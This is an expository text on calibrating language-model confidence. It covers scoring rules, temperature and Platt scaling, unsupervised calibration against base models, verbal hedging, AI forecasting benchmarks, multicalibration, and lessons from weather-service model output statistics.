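*BAS*, from April 2026, scores confidence by the results for users who rely on it. Each user accepts an answer only if its confidence is at least the user's threshold, *t*. An accepted right answer earns 1 point, an accepted wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and declining earns 0. With this penalty, accepting an answer earns 0 on average when its chance of being right is exactly *t*. A user with a threshold of 0.5 loses one point per accepted wrong answer, while a more cautious user with a threshold of 0.9 loses nine.

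The score then averages over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Users with a threshold above the stated confidence *s* decline and get nothing, so only thresholds up to *s* count:

right answer: ∫₀ˢ 1 dt = s

wrong answer: −∫₀ˢ t/(1 − t) dt = s + ln(1 − s)

If the answer has a true probability *p* of being right, the expected score is

s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s),

which is highest when *s* = *p*. The score is therefore proper. Unlike log loss, it punishes overconfidence much more than underconfidence: a right answer at a confidence of 1% still earns 0.01, whereas a wrong answer at 100% would lose infinitely many points. The researchers capped confidence at 99.99%, where an error costs 8.2 points, so a model's total depends partly on that choice of cap.

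On SimpleQA, all 12 models had negative scores, from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o mini. This means that, on average across the thresholds, users would have done better to decline every answer than to trust the stated percentages. ECE misses much of the difference between models. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same ECE (68% and 69%) and ranked their answers about equally well, but Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral −1.26 because Llama gave close to 100% confidence to more of its wrong answers.

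The researchers then corrected five of the models by isotonic regression, using 1,000 questions for the fit and another 1,000 for the test. GPT-4o graded the answers against a key, and its verdicts matched a human's in all 200 cases they checked. The last column below is the score for stating the model's overall accuracy every time, calculated from its accuracy in the main benchmark:

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | BAS before | BAS after | BAS of the base rate |
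|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 88.6% | 3.6% | −3.86 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 64.2% | 6.0% | −0.66 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 60.7% | 1.7% | −0.88 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1% | 1.5% | −2.97 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Phi-4 | 84.1% | 1.8% | −3.63 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The correction looks almost completely successful when measured by ECE. It also helped users by stopping the confidence from misleading them. Llama's score rose by almost three points, slightly more than it did from prompting for three candidate answers instead of one.

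But the corrected confidence was hardly more useful than the base rate. Llama got 19.4% of the questions right. Stating 19.4% confidence every time would earn 0.020 points per question, against 0.024 after correction, a difference well within the margin of error. Confidence scores that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones could have earned almost 0.194. A user who wanted at least an even chance of a right answer would have had to reject nearly every answer, which is reasonable on SimpleQA but doesn't help the user find the answers worth keeping.

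A high score doesn't prove that a model's confidence is informative. On medical questions, Llama was right 84% of the time and its raw confidence scored 0.57, but giving 84% confidence for every answer would have scored 0.55.

### Correction without graded answers

Grading medical or mathematical answers can require an expert, but ungraded questions are plentiful. Because base models tend to be calibrated when they answer directly, a developer can use the base model's confidence in place of the missing grades. The obvious way is to choose the temperature at which the post-trained model's probabilities *q* come closest to the base model's probabilities *p*, by minimising the average over all questions of

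Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i(T)),

where the sum runs over the answer options. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, show that this overshoots and leaves the post-trained model underconfident.

The trouble comes from questions on which the two models give different answers. Suppose the base model gives A 70% and the other options 10% each, while the post-trained model gives B the highest probability and the other three equal probabilities. No temperature can make A its top answer, so the closest match to the base model is 25% for every option, which requires an infinite temperature. Such questions raise the fitted temperature. The base model's confidence is also the wrong target for these questions, because it is confidence in A, and post-training has usually made the model more accurate.

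The proposed remedy, disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), fits the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same answer. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, with a separate temperature for each of 57 subjects, DACA reduced ECE from 23.7% to 8.6%. Temperature scaling with graded answers reached 9.8%, so using grades brought no advantage in this case. The reference model can come from another company. With Gemma's base model as the reference, DACA cut GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions from 21.2% to 7.0%.

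DACA fits the temperature on questions where the models agree and then applies it to all questions. The successor method that Luo and colleagues published in 2026 also uses the disagreements. It finds the layer at which the two models diverge and measures how evenly the post-trained model's commitment to its answer builds up over the layers that follow. It then fits a temperature that brings both this pattern and the final probabilities close to the base model's. The pattern gets more weight on questions where the models diverge more abruptly. On Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Gemma 3 27B, the ECE after DACA was roughly two to three times as high as after the newer method. The newer method needs access to the internal layers of both models, so an outsider could not apply it to GPT-4o.

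Both methods depend on the base model being calibrated on the questions it is asked. Nakkiran and colleagues found that calibration often fails when a model writes out its reasoning, and it may also fail on questions about common misconceptions. A developer with no graded answers would not notice either failure.

### Putting the corrected number into words

Chatbots usually express doubt in words such as "probably" or "I believe", which mean different things to different readers. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2025) therefore represents each phrase as a distribution over probabilities, estimated from surveys of readers. "Maybe", for example, could be a curve that peaks at 50%.

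Their correction changes how often a speaker uses each phrase. It calculates how much calibration error would change if, say, "maybe" replaced "likely", then searches for the set of replacements that most reduces the total error without altering the speaker's overall mix of phrases too much. The result is a table of recommended replacements, such as changing 30% of the speaker's uses of "likely" to "maybe". The table doesn't specify which 30%, so the method would have to choose at random, and the researchers set it to avoid such splits as far as possible.

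They tried the method on radiologists as well as language models. They compared the phrases in the chest X-ray reports of 2,662 patients at a Boston hospital with the findings of more detailed CT scans. The record resembles a weather service's, with the doctor's phrase as the forecast and the scan as the observation, although the CT reports sometimes expressed doubt too.

Yeh and colleagues rewrite the answer itself. Three small language models, standing in for human readers, each give three ratings of how confident an answer sounds. The researchers correct the average of the nine ratings with Platt scaling, fitted to past graded answers. They then look up the five hedging phrases whose usual interpretation is closest to the corrected value, and another language model rewrites the answer, drawing on those phrases. An answer that began "The treaty was signed in 1648" might become "The treaty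 was possibly signed in 1648".

The method also accepts other kinds of raw confidence, and agreement among 20 sampled answers worked best. The researchers fitted the correction on 30% of each of three question sets and tested it on the rest. Calibration error, measured by how confident the rewritten answers sounded, fell by 50% on multiple-choice questions, 59% on reading comprehension and 45% on questions about common misconceptions. Telling the model to hedge worked less well, as did giving the rewriting model the corrected probability without suggested phrases.

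These figures depend on language models' ratings of how confident a sentence sounds. The three raters were checked against human annotations, but people may still interpret "possibly" differently in a medical answer than in a quiz. Stating a probability beside the answer avoids that problem, though many readers find probabilities hard to use.

### AI forecasters of real events

Language-model systems that forecast events such as elections, interest-rate decisions and product launches are the closest parallel to weather forecasting. The system gives a probability that can be compared with what happened, so nobody has to judge whether a piece of text is right. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a widely used test called ForecastBench. According to Epoch AI, it takes some questions from prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of events, and generates others from databases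 of economic figures, conflicts and share prices.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which ten copies of a language model each search the news and give a probability. A supervising model looks for points where they disagree, runs further searches and may revise the average of their probabilities. Platt scaling, a statistical correction, then adjusts the result.

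Unlike chatbots answering factual questions, this system was too cautious. Its forecasts hedged towards 50%, which the researchers attribute to post-training. The correction therefore pushes probabilities outwards:

logit(g(s)) = √3 × logit(s).

It raises 60% to 67% and 85% to 95%, and lowers 30% to 19%. With no intercept, it amounts to temperature scaling with a temperature of 0.58. The factor √3 comes from earlier theoretical work on combining forecasts, and the researchers adopted it so as not to tune the system to their own test. They compared it with fitted corrections on 498 ForecastBench questions, starting from the plain average of the ten forecasts:

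| Correction | Record used for the fit | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.1140 |
| Platt scaling, factor √3 | None | 0.1076 |
| Platt scaling | The other questions in the test | 0.1071 |
| Platt scaling | A different set of questions | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | The other questions in the test | 0.1097 |
| Isotonic regression | A different set of questions | 0.1134 |

The fixed factor improved the score by 5.6%, and fitting the correction to nearly 500 resolved questions added almost no further improvement. Isotonic regression did worse than Platt scaling, as expected with such a short record. A record of forecasts about world events grows much more slowly than a weather service's, because each question resolves only once and may take months.

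The gain was still enough to move the system from behind superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions, to slightly ahead of them. The superforecasters scored 0.1110 on the same questions, and the difference between them and the corrected system is not statistically significant. The corrected system stayed ahead when the researchers applied the same kind of correction to the superforecasters' median, using the factor that gave the median its best score.

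Alur and colleagues say that such a correction helps only when the original forecast is on the right side of 50%. That is true of a single event, but whether it helps a group of forecasts depends on how often the events happen. Moving forecasts from 40% to 33%, for example, improves the average Brier score if the events happen less than about 37% of the time and worsens it otherwise. The correction will therefore worsen the score of a system that doesn't hedge.

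That may explain why Platt scaling made a later forecaster's Brier score 1.7% worse. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested this forecaster, which was based on GPT-5.1, on ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. Platt scaling also made related forecasts less consistent. If exactly one of three outcomes must happen, their probabilities should add up to 100%. Multiplying the log odds of three 33% forecasts by √3 lowers each forecast to 23%, and the total falls to 69%.

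The researchers' own correction uses much more than the forecaster's original probability. For each question, another model writes related questions, such as whether a candidate will win by one point or by five. The forecaster answers them all, and a smaller language model trained on resolved questions reads the probabilities and the reasoning behind them, then produces new probabilities. This improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. When the researchers withheld the reasoning, the gain shrank to 2.7%. Averaging ten separate runs of the forecaster improved the score by 6.6%. As with weather models, most of the improvement came from information that the raw probability did not contain.

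### How AI forecasters compare with people

The AIA result came from questions whose outcomes were already known when the system ran. A news search can then return an article written after the event, even with a date limit. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this as its reason for distrusting claims, based on such tests, that AI systems equal superforecasters.

Alur and colleagues screened their searches for such leaks and also ran a live test. On 64 markets that closed in August 2025, the system scored 0.100 and the market price 0.111, but 64 markets are too few to confirm a difference. On 1,610 already resolved questions from busy markets, the market price did better, scoring 0.111 against the system's 0.126.

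AI systems have improved quickly since then. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* put the best model's Brier score at 0.101 and the superforecasters' at 0.081. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably caught up. One of them, Cassi, breaks each question into smaller ones, retrieves recent news, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh the reasoning behind them.

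Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human figures date from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the comparison does rely on a statistical adjustment between different sets of questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) adds that ForecastBench gives its forecasters the current market price for market questions. After allowing for the number of tests, none of the 527 forecasters listed in August 2026 had clearly beaten that price, though Cassi and the superforecasters' median came closest. Equal scores on those questions may therefore be partly due to both staying near the market price.

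Tournaments with new questions avoid the problem of an old human baseline. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly matches a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' score relative to the professionals, where zero means equal:

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
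| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better, but four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot. In a separate Metaculus competition open to both, AI agents held five of the top ten places in August 2026, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with a company that builds such agents.

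## One correction for many kinds of question

A correction can be right on average and wrong for every kind of question in the record. Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.90 for each of 1,000 answers. It gets 85% of the 800 geography answers right, but only 35% of the 200 answers about drug doses. Overall, 75% of the answers are right, so a correction fitted on the whole record gives every answer a confidence of 0.75. The expected calibration error (ECE) is then zero, but the confidence is 10 points too low for geography and 40 points too high for drug doses. The correction makes the geography error larger, since the original confidence was only 5 points too high.

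The pooled correction lowers the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.1875. Stating 0.85 for geography and 0.35 for drug doses would lower it to 0.1475. The difference between the last two scores is the grouping loss:

0.8 × 0.10² + 0.2 × 0.40² = 0.04.

Four-fifths of this loss comes from the drug doses, which make up a fifth of the answers. If a check costs €3 and a missed error €10, as in the earlier example, checking pays when the chance of an error is above 30%. A user who trusts the 0.75 assumes a 25% chance of error, so they check nothing and miss all 130 wrong doses. The 0.75 also depends on the mix of questions, and would be 15 percentage points too high if half of them were about drug doses.

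### How the MOS developers divided their record

The American weather service faced the same choice with its stations. According to Dallavalle, the developers of model output statistics (MOS) wanted a separate rain equation for each station but had too few past forecasts, so they pooled all the stations and fitted one equation for each forecast period. Stations still got different probabilities of rain, because the weather model predicted different humidity and wind for each. But two stations with the same predictions got the same probability, even if one was sheltered by a mountain range.

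The developers grouped stations into regions for the first nationwide equations by judgement, after looking at how often it rained at each station when the model predicted a given humidity. The same model output therefore meant roughly the same chance of rain throughout a region. The developers made the regions smaller as each new season added data.

The developers divided the record more finely for some kinds of weather than for others. For wind, they considered about 200 cases at a station enough for a separate equation. Low cloud is rare, so for cloud height they kept pooling stations by region. Each station had its own temperature equations, which at first covered half a year each. In 1975, with more data, the developers switched to three-month seasons, and the forecasts improved.

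Developers could also add a predictor instead of dividing the record. The early temperature forecasts had biases that varied by month. A separate equation for each month might have corrected them, but each equation would have had little data. The developers instead added the sine and cosine of the day of the year as candidate predictors, which removed most of the bias. For thunderstorms, they multiplied the local frequency of storms by the model's forecast of how unstable the air would be. This predictor allowed one equation to cover areas that had previously needed separate ones.

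### Bias, noise and partial pooling

Pooling causes bias, because it gives a group the average of other groups. Splitting causes noise, because each group then has fewer cases. Suppose a group's true accuracy is *p*, and the pooled correction gives it *q*. The squared error of the pooled figure is (p − q)². If the developer instead uses the share of right answers among *n* graded answers from the group, the squared error averages p(1 − p)/n. The group's own figure is therefore better on average when

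n > p(1 − p) / (p − q)².

For drug doses, this is 0.2275/0.16, or about 1.4, so two graded answers give a better estimate than the pooled figure. Geography needs 13. A subject with a true accuracy of 70%, five points below the pooled figure, needs 85. These numbers apply to a single level of raw confidence, and the developer doesn't know *p* in advance.

Partial pooling is a compromise between the two. It moves each group's own figure towards the pooled one, and moves it further when the group is small:

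estimate = (right answers in the group + k × q) / (n + k).

This is like adding *k* imaginary answers to each group, with the pooled accuracy. The best *k* is the typical variance of a single outcome divided by the variance of true accuracy between groups. If the pooled accuracy is 75% and groups typically differ from it by 10 points, *k* is about 0.18/0.01, or 18. A group with 200 graded drug doses, 70 of them right, then has an estimated accuracy of (70 + 13.5)/218, or 38%, close to its own 35%.

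If the developer had graded only five answers about doses and two were right, the estimate would be 67%. Partial pooling reduces the average error over many groups, but it can leave a large error in a small group that is very different from the rest. A developer who suspects that a subject is unusual and dangerous should grade more answers on it.

Another compromise is to share most of an equation across groups and fit only one number for each. The 1972 snow equation, for example, used a separate threshold for each station. The developers pooled each station's forecasts for different times of day to have enough cases to fit even that one number. The equivalent in Platt scaling would be one slope for all subjects and a separate intercept for each.

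### Separate corrections for groups of questions

A weather forecast comes with a known place and season, but a question to a chatbot has no such labels. A developer could group questions by subject, difficulty, language or the kind of answer they need. Grouping helps only if accuracy differs between the groups and software can assign a question to its group before anyone knows whether the answer is right.

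*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to form groups. In the first, a program turns each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that questions with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then looks for clusters. In the second, a language model answers yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics or is ambiguous. These groups are easier to understand, but the extra questions take time and the model may answer them wrongly.

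Clusters gave a large improvement in one of the three programming tasks in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 14 open models to repair bugs, repair security faults, and revise code in response to a human reviewer's comments. They used the lowest probability that the model gave to any token in its revision as the raw confidence. Most tokens are easy to predict, so an average hides the few doubtful ones.

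They fitted Platt scaling once for all the cases in a task, and then separately for each cluster of similar cases. These are some of the results for the reviewers' comments, where a revision counted as right if it brought the code closer to the human-written version:

| Model | ECE, one correction | ECE, by cluster | Brier, one correction | Brier, by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
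| DeepSeek LLM 67B | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite 16B | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

ECE fell for 12 of the 14 models and stayed the same for two. When only an exact match with the human version counted as right, it fell for 11 and rose for one, from 0.06 to 0.10. For bug repair, a single correction brought ECE down to between 0.04 and 0.08, and separate corrections typically lowered it by only about two more points. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the cases. The bugs and security faults each broke one of a fixed set of rules, but a reviewer can ask for anything.

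For revisions that did not belong to any cluster, the researchers used either the pooled correction or the raw confidence, whichever worked better. On the reviewers' comments, the raw confidence worked better in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and criterion. A pooled correction can therefore be worse than none, as it was for geography in the invented example.

The reported gains are probably somewhat too large, because the researchers chose the clustering settings that scored best on the test cases. They also found that 20% to 40% of the 900 test cases were needed to find good settings, so a developer would need another 180 to 360 graded revisions on top of about 1,900 for fitting the corrections.

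### Predicting the correction for a new subject

A developer may have no graded answers for a new subject. For this case, *Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) trains a small network to predict the temperature to use in temperature scaling. The network predicts a temperature for each question from the language model's activations, and the average over a batch of questions from the subject becomes the temperature for that subject.

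To train the network, they used graded questions from 56 of 57 exam subjects and minimised the log loss after scaling. They also added a mild penalty for temperatures far from 1. They then tested it on the remaining subject without using its grades, and repeated this for all 57. The network works much like partial pooling, because it learns from all the subjects together but can still give each one its own temperature. The average results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model were:

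| Source of the temperature | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.260 | 0.191 |
| One temperature from the other subjects | 0.119 | 0.166 |
| Thermometer | 0.078 | 0.162 |
| The subject's own graded answers | 0.062 | 0.161 |

The last row is a best case because it uses the grades of the test questions. One pooled temperature still achieved five-sixths of the possible gain in Brier score, so treating the subjects separately mattered much less here than in the example of geography and drug doses. With fewer than 30 graded answers from a subject, Thermometer had a lower ECE than a temperature fitted on those answers.

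Thermometer's advantage depends on how similar the new subject is to the old ones. On 23 more varied tasks, it did no better than a single pooled temperature for the same Llama model, though it did better on 20 of the 23 for another model. For free-text answers, the ECE was 0.065 with Thermometer, 0.071 with a pooled temperature and 0.029 with the subject's own grades. In MIT EECS's *Method prevents an AI model from being overconfident about wrong answers*, Soumya Ghosh, one of the developers, says a version that works on any task is an aspirational goal.

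### Multicalibration

Separate corrections give conflicting confidence levels when a question belongs to several groups. Suppose 200 of the 800 geography questions ask for a number, such as the population of Lyon, and the model gets 70% of these right and 90% of the other 600. All the drug-dose questions ask for a number too. A correction by subject gives the Lyon answer 85% confidence, and a correction for all questions that ask for a number gives it 52.5%, but the model gets 70% of the geography questions that ask for a number right.

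Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stricter standard, multicalibration, to prevent unfair predictions about people. Suppose a bank predicts who will repay a loan and gives everyone in a poor community that community's average probability. The prediction is calibrated for the community, but it harms the members who are likely to repay. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group on a chosen list, including overlapping groups:

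P(y = 1 | stated probability p, case in group G) ≈ p, for every listed G and every p.

A simple algorithm achieves this on the record. It looks at every combination of a group and a stated probability, and calculates

(share of all cases in the combination) × (gap between observed frequency and stated probability)².

The procedure shifts the probabilities in the combination with the largest value by the size of the gap, rounds them to a fixed grid, and starts again. It stops when the remaining error in every group is below a set tolerance.

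In the invented record, all the answers start at 0.90. The value is 0.2 × 0.55² = 0.061 for drug doses, 0.056 for all questions that ask for a number, and 0.002 for geography. Drug doses have the largest value, so the algorithm moves them to 0.35 first. Among the answers still at 0.90, those to questions that ask for a number now have the largest value, and the algorithm moves them to 0.70. The remaining 600 answers at 0.90 are right 90% of the time, so the algorithm stops. The Brier score is now 0.1415, compared with 0.1475 for separate corrections by subject.

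Each shift lowers the mean squared error, apart from a small effect of rounding, and that error can't fall below zero, so the algorithm has to stop. Detommaso and colleagues give a limit of 4/α² rounds for a tolerance α. When the algorithm stops, the average squared gap within a group is less than α divided by the group's share of all cases. With α = 0.01, the typical gap can be up to 22 points in a group with a fifth of the questions. For a group with 1% of the questions, the limit is 100 points, the largest gap possible.

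The guarantee on new questions also requires enough data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give a first, rough bound on the number of graded cases needed. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so doubling the number of groups hardly changes it. But it also grows with the sixth power of one divided by the smallest group's share, so halving that share multiplies the bound by 64. They also describe ways to lower the bound.

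When Detommaso and colleagues applied the method to language models, the original algorithm fitted the record too closely, because many of its combinations contained few answers. Their improved version adjusts larger sets, such as all answers in a group with a confidence of at least 0.7. It fits an S-shaped curve to each set instead of shifting every answer equally, and stops when a separate batch of graded answers shows no further improvement. They tested it on exam questions with four open models, using the probability of "true" as the raw confidence:

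| Correction | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.305 |
| Original multicalibration algorithm | 0.252 |
| One S-shaped curve for all questions | 0.228 |
| Improved multicalibration algorithm | 0.225 |
| Logistic regression with a term for each group | 0.224 |

The original algorithm did worse than a single curve, and the improved one did only slightly better. A method that resembles MOS and uses membership in each group as a 0/1 predictor did best. It guarantees that the average confidence in each group is right, but not that every level of confidence within the group is calibrated.

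In a separate comparison, the improved algorithm had a smaller calibration error than the single curve in all 16 topics, usually by a small margin. The average squared gap fell from 0.038 to 0.024 for security questions. For religion it was still 0.064, a typical gap of 25 points, though chance inflates such figures when a topic has few questions.

### What a single user can conclude

A model can be calibrated on two groups of questions but miscalibrated where they overlap. Suppose a model assigns 75% confidence to 500 medical answers and to 500 answers in Portuguese, with 100 answers in both groups. If 50 of those 100 and 325 of the other 400 in each group are right, the model is right 75% of the time in both groups. But someone who asks a medical question in Portuguese has only a 50% chance of getting a right answer.

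A developer can add medical questions in Portuguese to the list as a separate group, but can't do this for every combination. Twenty yes-or-no properties produce more than a million combinations, most of which would never occur in a record of 1,000 answers. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that keeping confidence calibrated in every possible subgroup would essentially require perfect predictions, which a small sample can't provide. A subgroup could be a single question, whose answer may simply be right or wrong.

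A corrected confidence of 35% on a drug dose therefore means that about 35% of the graded answers the correction treats as similar were right. It can't show whether this particular dose is right. A user may also know something the correction ignores, such as that the patient is a newborn. If the record contains few questions about newborns, the true chance of a right answer could be well above or below 35%, and the user can't tell which from the number alone. The developer could help by displaying the group and its number of graded answers beside the confidence, such as "drug doses, 200 answers".

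## When the forecasting model is replaced

Glahn and Lowry called stored model output "a perishable commodity" because a correction describes the errors of one particular model. Suppose a weather model's temperatures are always 2 °C too low, and the correction adds 2 °C. If the developers fix the fault, the correction still adds 2 °C, and the published forecasts become 2 °C too warm. Dallavalle recounts that Glahn had said in 1968 that the model should change little while the service collects its record, and should still be essentially the same when the correction goes into use.

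The American developers sometimes protected their equations by leaving out the predictors most likely to change. In 1980 and 1981 they expected changes in how their model treated the lowest layer of the atmosphere, so they removed that layer's values from the temperature and wind equations. The wind forecasts were about as good without them. The developers were less well prepared in Alaska, where a new model replaced the old one in August 1980. The service fed the new model's output into the old equations, and the forecasts deteriorated. New equations arrived two years later.

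### The American model change of 2001

In May 2000 the US National Weather Service introduced new MOS equations for its global model. The model's developers then wanted to change how it handled clouds and tropical storms. From March 2001 they ran the revised version alongside the one in use, and the MOS team put the revised version's output through the existing equations. Erickson, Dallavalle and Carroll describe three tests, each about a month long, in *The New AVN/MRF MOS Development and Model Changes*.

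In the March test, the revised model's corrected temperatures were about 2 °F (1.1 °C) colder than the old model's at most lead times, and they were less accurate. Forecasts of rain and cloud were no less accurate than before. The modellers traced the problem to an error in the formula for how much sunlight snow reflects. They fixed the error on 14 April.

They then reran February with the repaired version. On average, the forecasts went from about 1 °F too warm to 0.5 °F too cold. Overall accuracy improved slightly, though Alaska's forecasts became 1.5 °F too cold. In a third test, from mid-April to mid-May, the forecasts were again too cold and somewhat less accurate.

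The service introduced the new version on 16 May anyway, because it produced fewer false alarms of tropical storms and the service judged this more important than the temperature bias. A better model can therefore make some corrected forecasts worse until somebody refits the correction.

The MOS team tried a quick repair that needed no new record. Each day they compared yesterday's 24-hour forecast with the temperature from which today's run started, and subtracted the difference from today's forecast:

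corrected forecast = new forecast − (yesterday's forecast for now − temperature now).

If yesterday's run predicted 12 °C for this morning and the temperature is 14 °C, the model was 2 °C too cold, so its forecast of 15 °C for Thursday becomes 17 °C. The team applied this correction to the model's temperatures at several heights and refitted the equations with the adjusted values. The correction removed about 1.5 °F of the cold bias at all but the shortest lead time and was still working at the end of August.

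Probabilities are harder to correct this quickly. One day's temperature error is a rough measurement of the bias, but the service learns almost nothing from one wet day after a forecast of 30%. Erickson and colleagues expected that adjusting rain probabilities from a month of recent forecasts could be difficult for this reason. The same problem applies to language models, because each graded answer is only right or wrong.

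### How much of the old record to keep

After a model change, a statistician can fit the correction using only the few cases from the new version or include older cases as well. The new cases come from the model now in use, but a correction fitted to so few cases is noisy.

Erickson and colleagues tested equations based on records of different lengths on the new model's output for mid-April to mid-May 2001. The equations in use drew on forecasts from 1992 to 1999, which came from several versions of the model. A second set used forecasts from 1997 to 2000 and did almost as well. A third used only 1999 and 2000, after the last major change, and had the largest errors. All three records ended before the new version existed, so the test could not show how well equations based on a short record from that version would have done.

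In June 2006 the service replaced its main regional model, called Eta, with a new one. In *On the Ability to Develop MOS Guidance with Short Dependent Samples*, Antolik and Baker fitted temperature and humidity equations on half a winter of the new model's output. Adding output from Eta reduced the errors. Adding a winter of Eta output also improved the equations fitted on a full winter of the new model's output. Antolik and Baker suggest that mixing worked because the two models were fairly similar.

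In *Remember the past*, Lang, Lerch and colleagues (2020) studied the same choice for the method that corrects both the centre and the spread of an ensemble. They used ECMWF's temperature forecasts, made half a day to three days ahead, for 15 stations in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. The usual approach refits the correction every day on the latest 40 days of data. A second adds the 81 days around the same date in each of up to four earlier years. A third fits smooth seasonal curves once to four years of data.

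The 40-day fits jumped from week to week, while the two multi-year methods changed smoothly with the seasons. Overall, the multi-year methods improved the continuous ranked probability score by a median of about 3% to 5%.

In March 2016 ECMWF moved to a finer grid, which changed the model's ground elevation. Lang and colleagues tested the methods on a period before the change, on the two years immediately after it, and on a later period when the multi-year record contained forecasts from both versions. On the plains and near the mountains, a long record kept most of its advantage in all three periods.

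At the five mountain stations, the advantage of including old data disappeared in the first two years after the model changed, though the forecasts were not clearly worse than those from the 40-day window. Air usually gets colder with height, so if the new grid raises a valley floor by 300 metres, the model's temperature there can fall by about 2 °C, and the old version's errors are a poor guide to the new version's. The advantage returned once the record included enough forecasts from the new version.

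Statisticians can also keep the old cases and include the model version as a predictor in the correction. Vannitsem and colleagues mention a 0/1 predictor as one way to do this. The fit can then estimate a different bias for each version while keeping the other parameters the same across versions. Vannitsem and colleagues also note that for rare events, a long record from several versions may be more useful than a short one from a single version.

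### Running the new model on old dates

A service can run the new model on past dates for which it already knows the weather, instead of waiting for new cases. These runs are called reforecasts. The American service first did this for MOS with its Nested Grid Model, which had entered service in 1985 but kept changing until October 1987. The MOS team wanted at least two seasons of stable output, so between August and December 1988 they reran the model for a whole year of past dates. The first equations followed in July 1989.

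Hamill and colleagues took the idea much further. They used an unchanged 1998 version of the American global model, with grid points roughly 200 km apart, to produce 15 runs for every day from 1979 onwards. They kept running that version daily, so each new forecast came from the same model as the past ones.

To correct a rain forecast, they looked for similar forecasts in the past:

1. Take the average of the 15 runs at 16 grid points around the place.
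2. Compare this pattern with the forecasts for the same lead time in all other years, within 45 days of the same calendar date.
3. Select the 75 dates with the most similar forecasts.
4. Look up how much rain fell on those dates. If more than 10 mm fell on 50 of the 75, the probability of more than 10 mm is 67%.

The method compares a new forecast with past forecasts, so it corrects the model's bias without a separate step. If the model always predicts too much rain, the 75 matching forecasts did too, and less rain fell on those dates than they predicted. Medford, Oregon, lies in the dry area behind a mountain range that the model's smoothed terrain could not represent. The model usually predicted too much rain for the town, and the observations from the matching dates lowered the forecast.

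In the winters of 2002 and 2003, an old, coarse model with this correction was much more skilful than the uncorrected ensemble then in use, whose grid was about twice as fine. Most of the gain came from resolution, because the observations added local detail that the model lacked.

Hamill and colleagues also tested how long the record had to be. For 2.5 mm of rain in a day, 24 years of reforecasts were hardly better than three. For 25 mm they were clearly better, because a short record contains few forecasts of heavy rain to match with a new one. However long the record is, the method cannot predict rain heavier than any before, because it can only return amounts that have already fallen.

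Estimating even a simple average error can take many years of data. Near Kansas City, single-year estimates of the model's temperature bias varied between years by more than the size of the bias at most lead times and seasons. A service that estimated the bias from one year could easily get its sign wrong.

Reforecasts use computing time that could otherwise go toward a finer grid. Hamill and colleagues suggested a companion model with half the detail and half as many runs, which would use 1/32 of the computing time. Sixteen years of reforecasts would then take as much computing as six months of the main forecast.

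### A stale correction for a language model

In the earlier batch of 1,000 answers, the model gave 600 answers a confidence of 0.95 and was right on 75% of them, so the correction turned 0.95 into 0.75. Suppose a new model replaces it and is right on 90% of the answers it gives a confidence of 0.95. The old correction still gives 0.75, which is 15 points too low, while the raw confidence is 5 points too high. For these answers, the old correction adds 0.15² = 0.0225 to the Brier score and the raw confidence adds 0.05² = 0.0025, so the user would be better off with no correction.

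An outdated correction can also cost money. Suppose checking an answer costs €3 and missing an error costs €15, so that checking pays when the chance of an error is above 20%. With the old correction, the user assumes a 25% chance of error and checks all 600 answers, which costs €1,800. With the raw confidence, the user checks none, misses 60 errors and loses €900.

The old correction still beats no correction if the new model has improved only a little. The old correction lowers 0.95 to 0.75, and the midpoint between them is 0.85, so it helps if the new model is right less than 85% of the time when it gives 0.95. If the new model is right only 60% of the time, 0.75 is still too high, but it is closer to the truth than 0.95.

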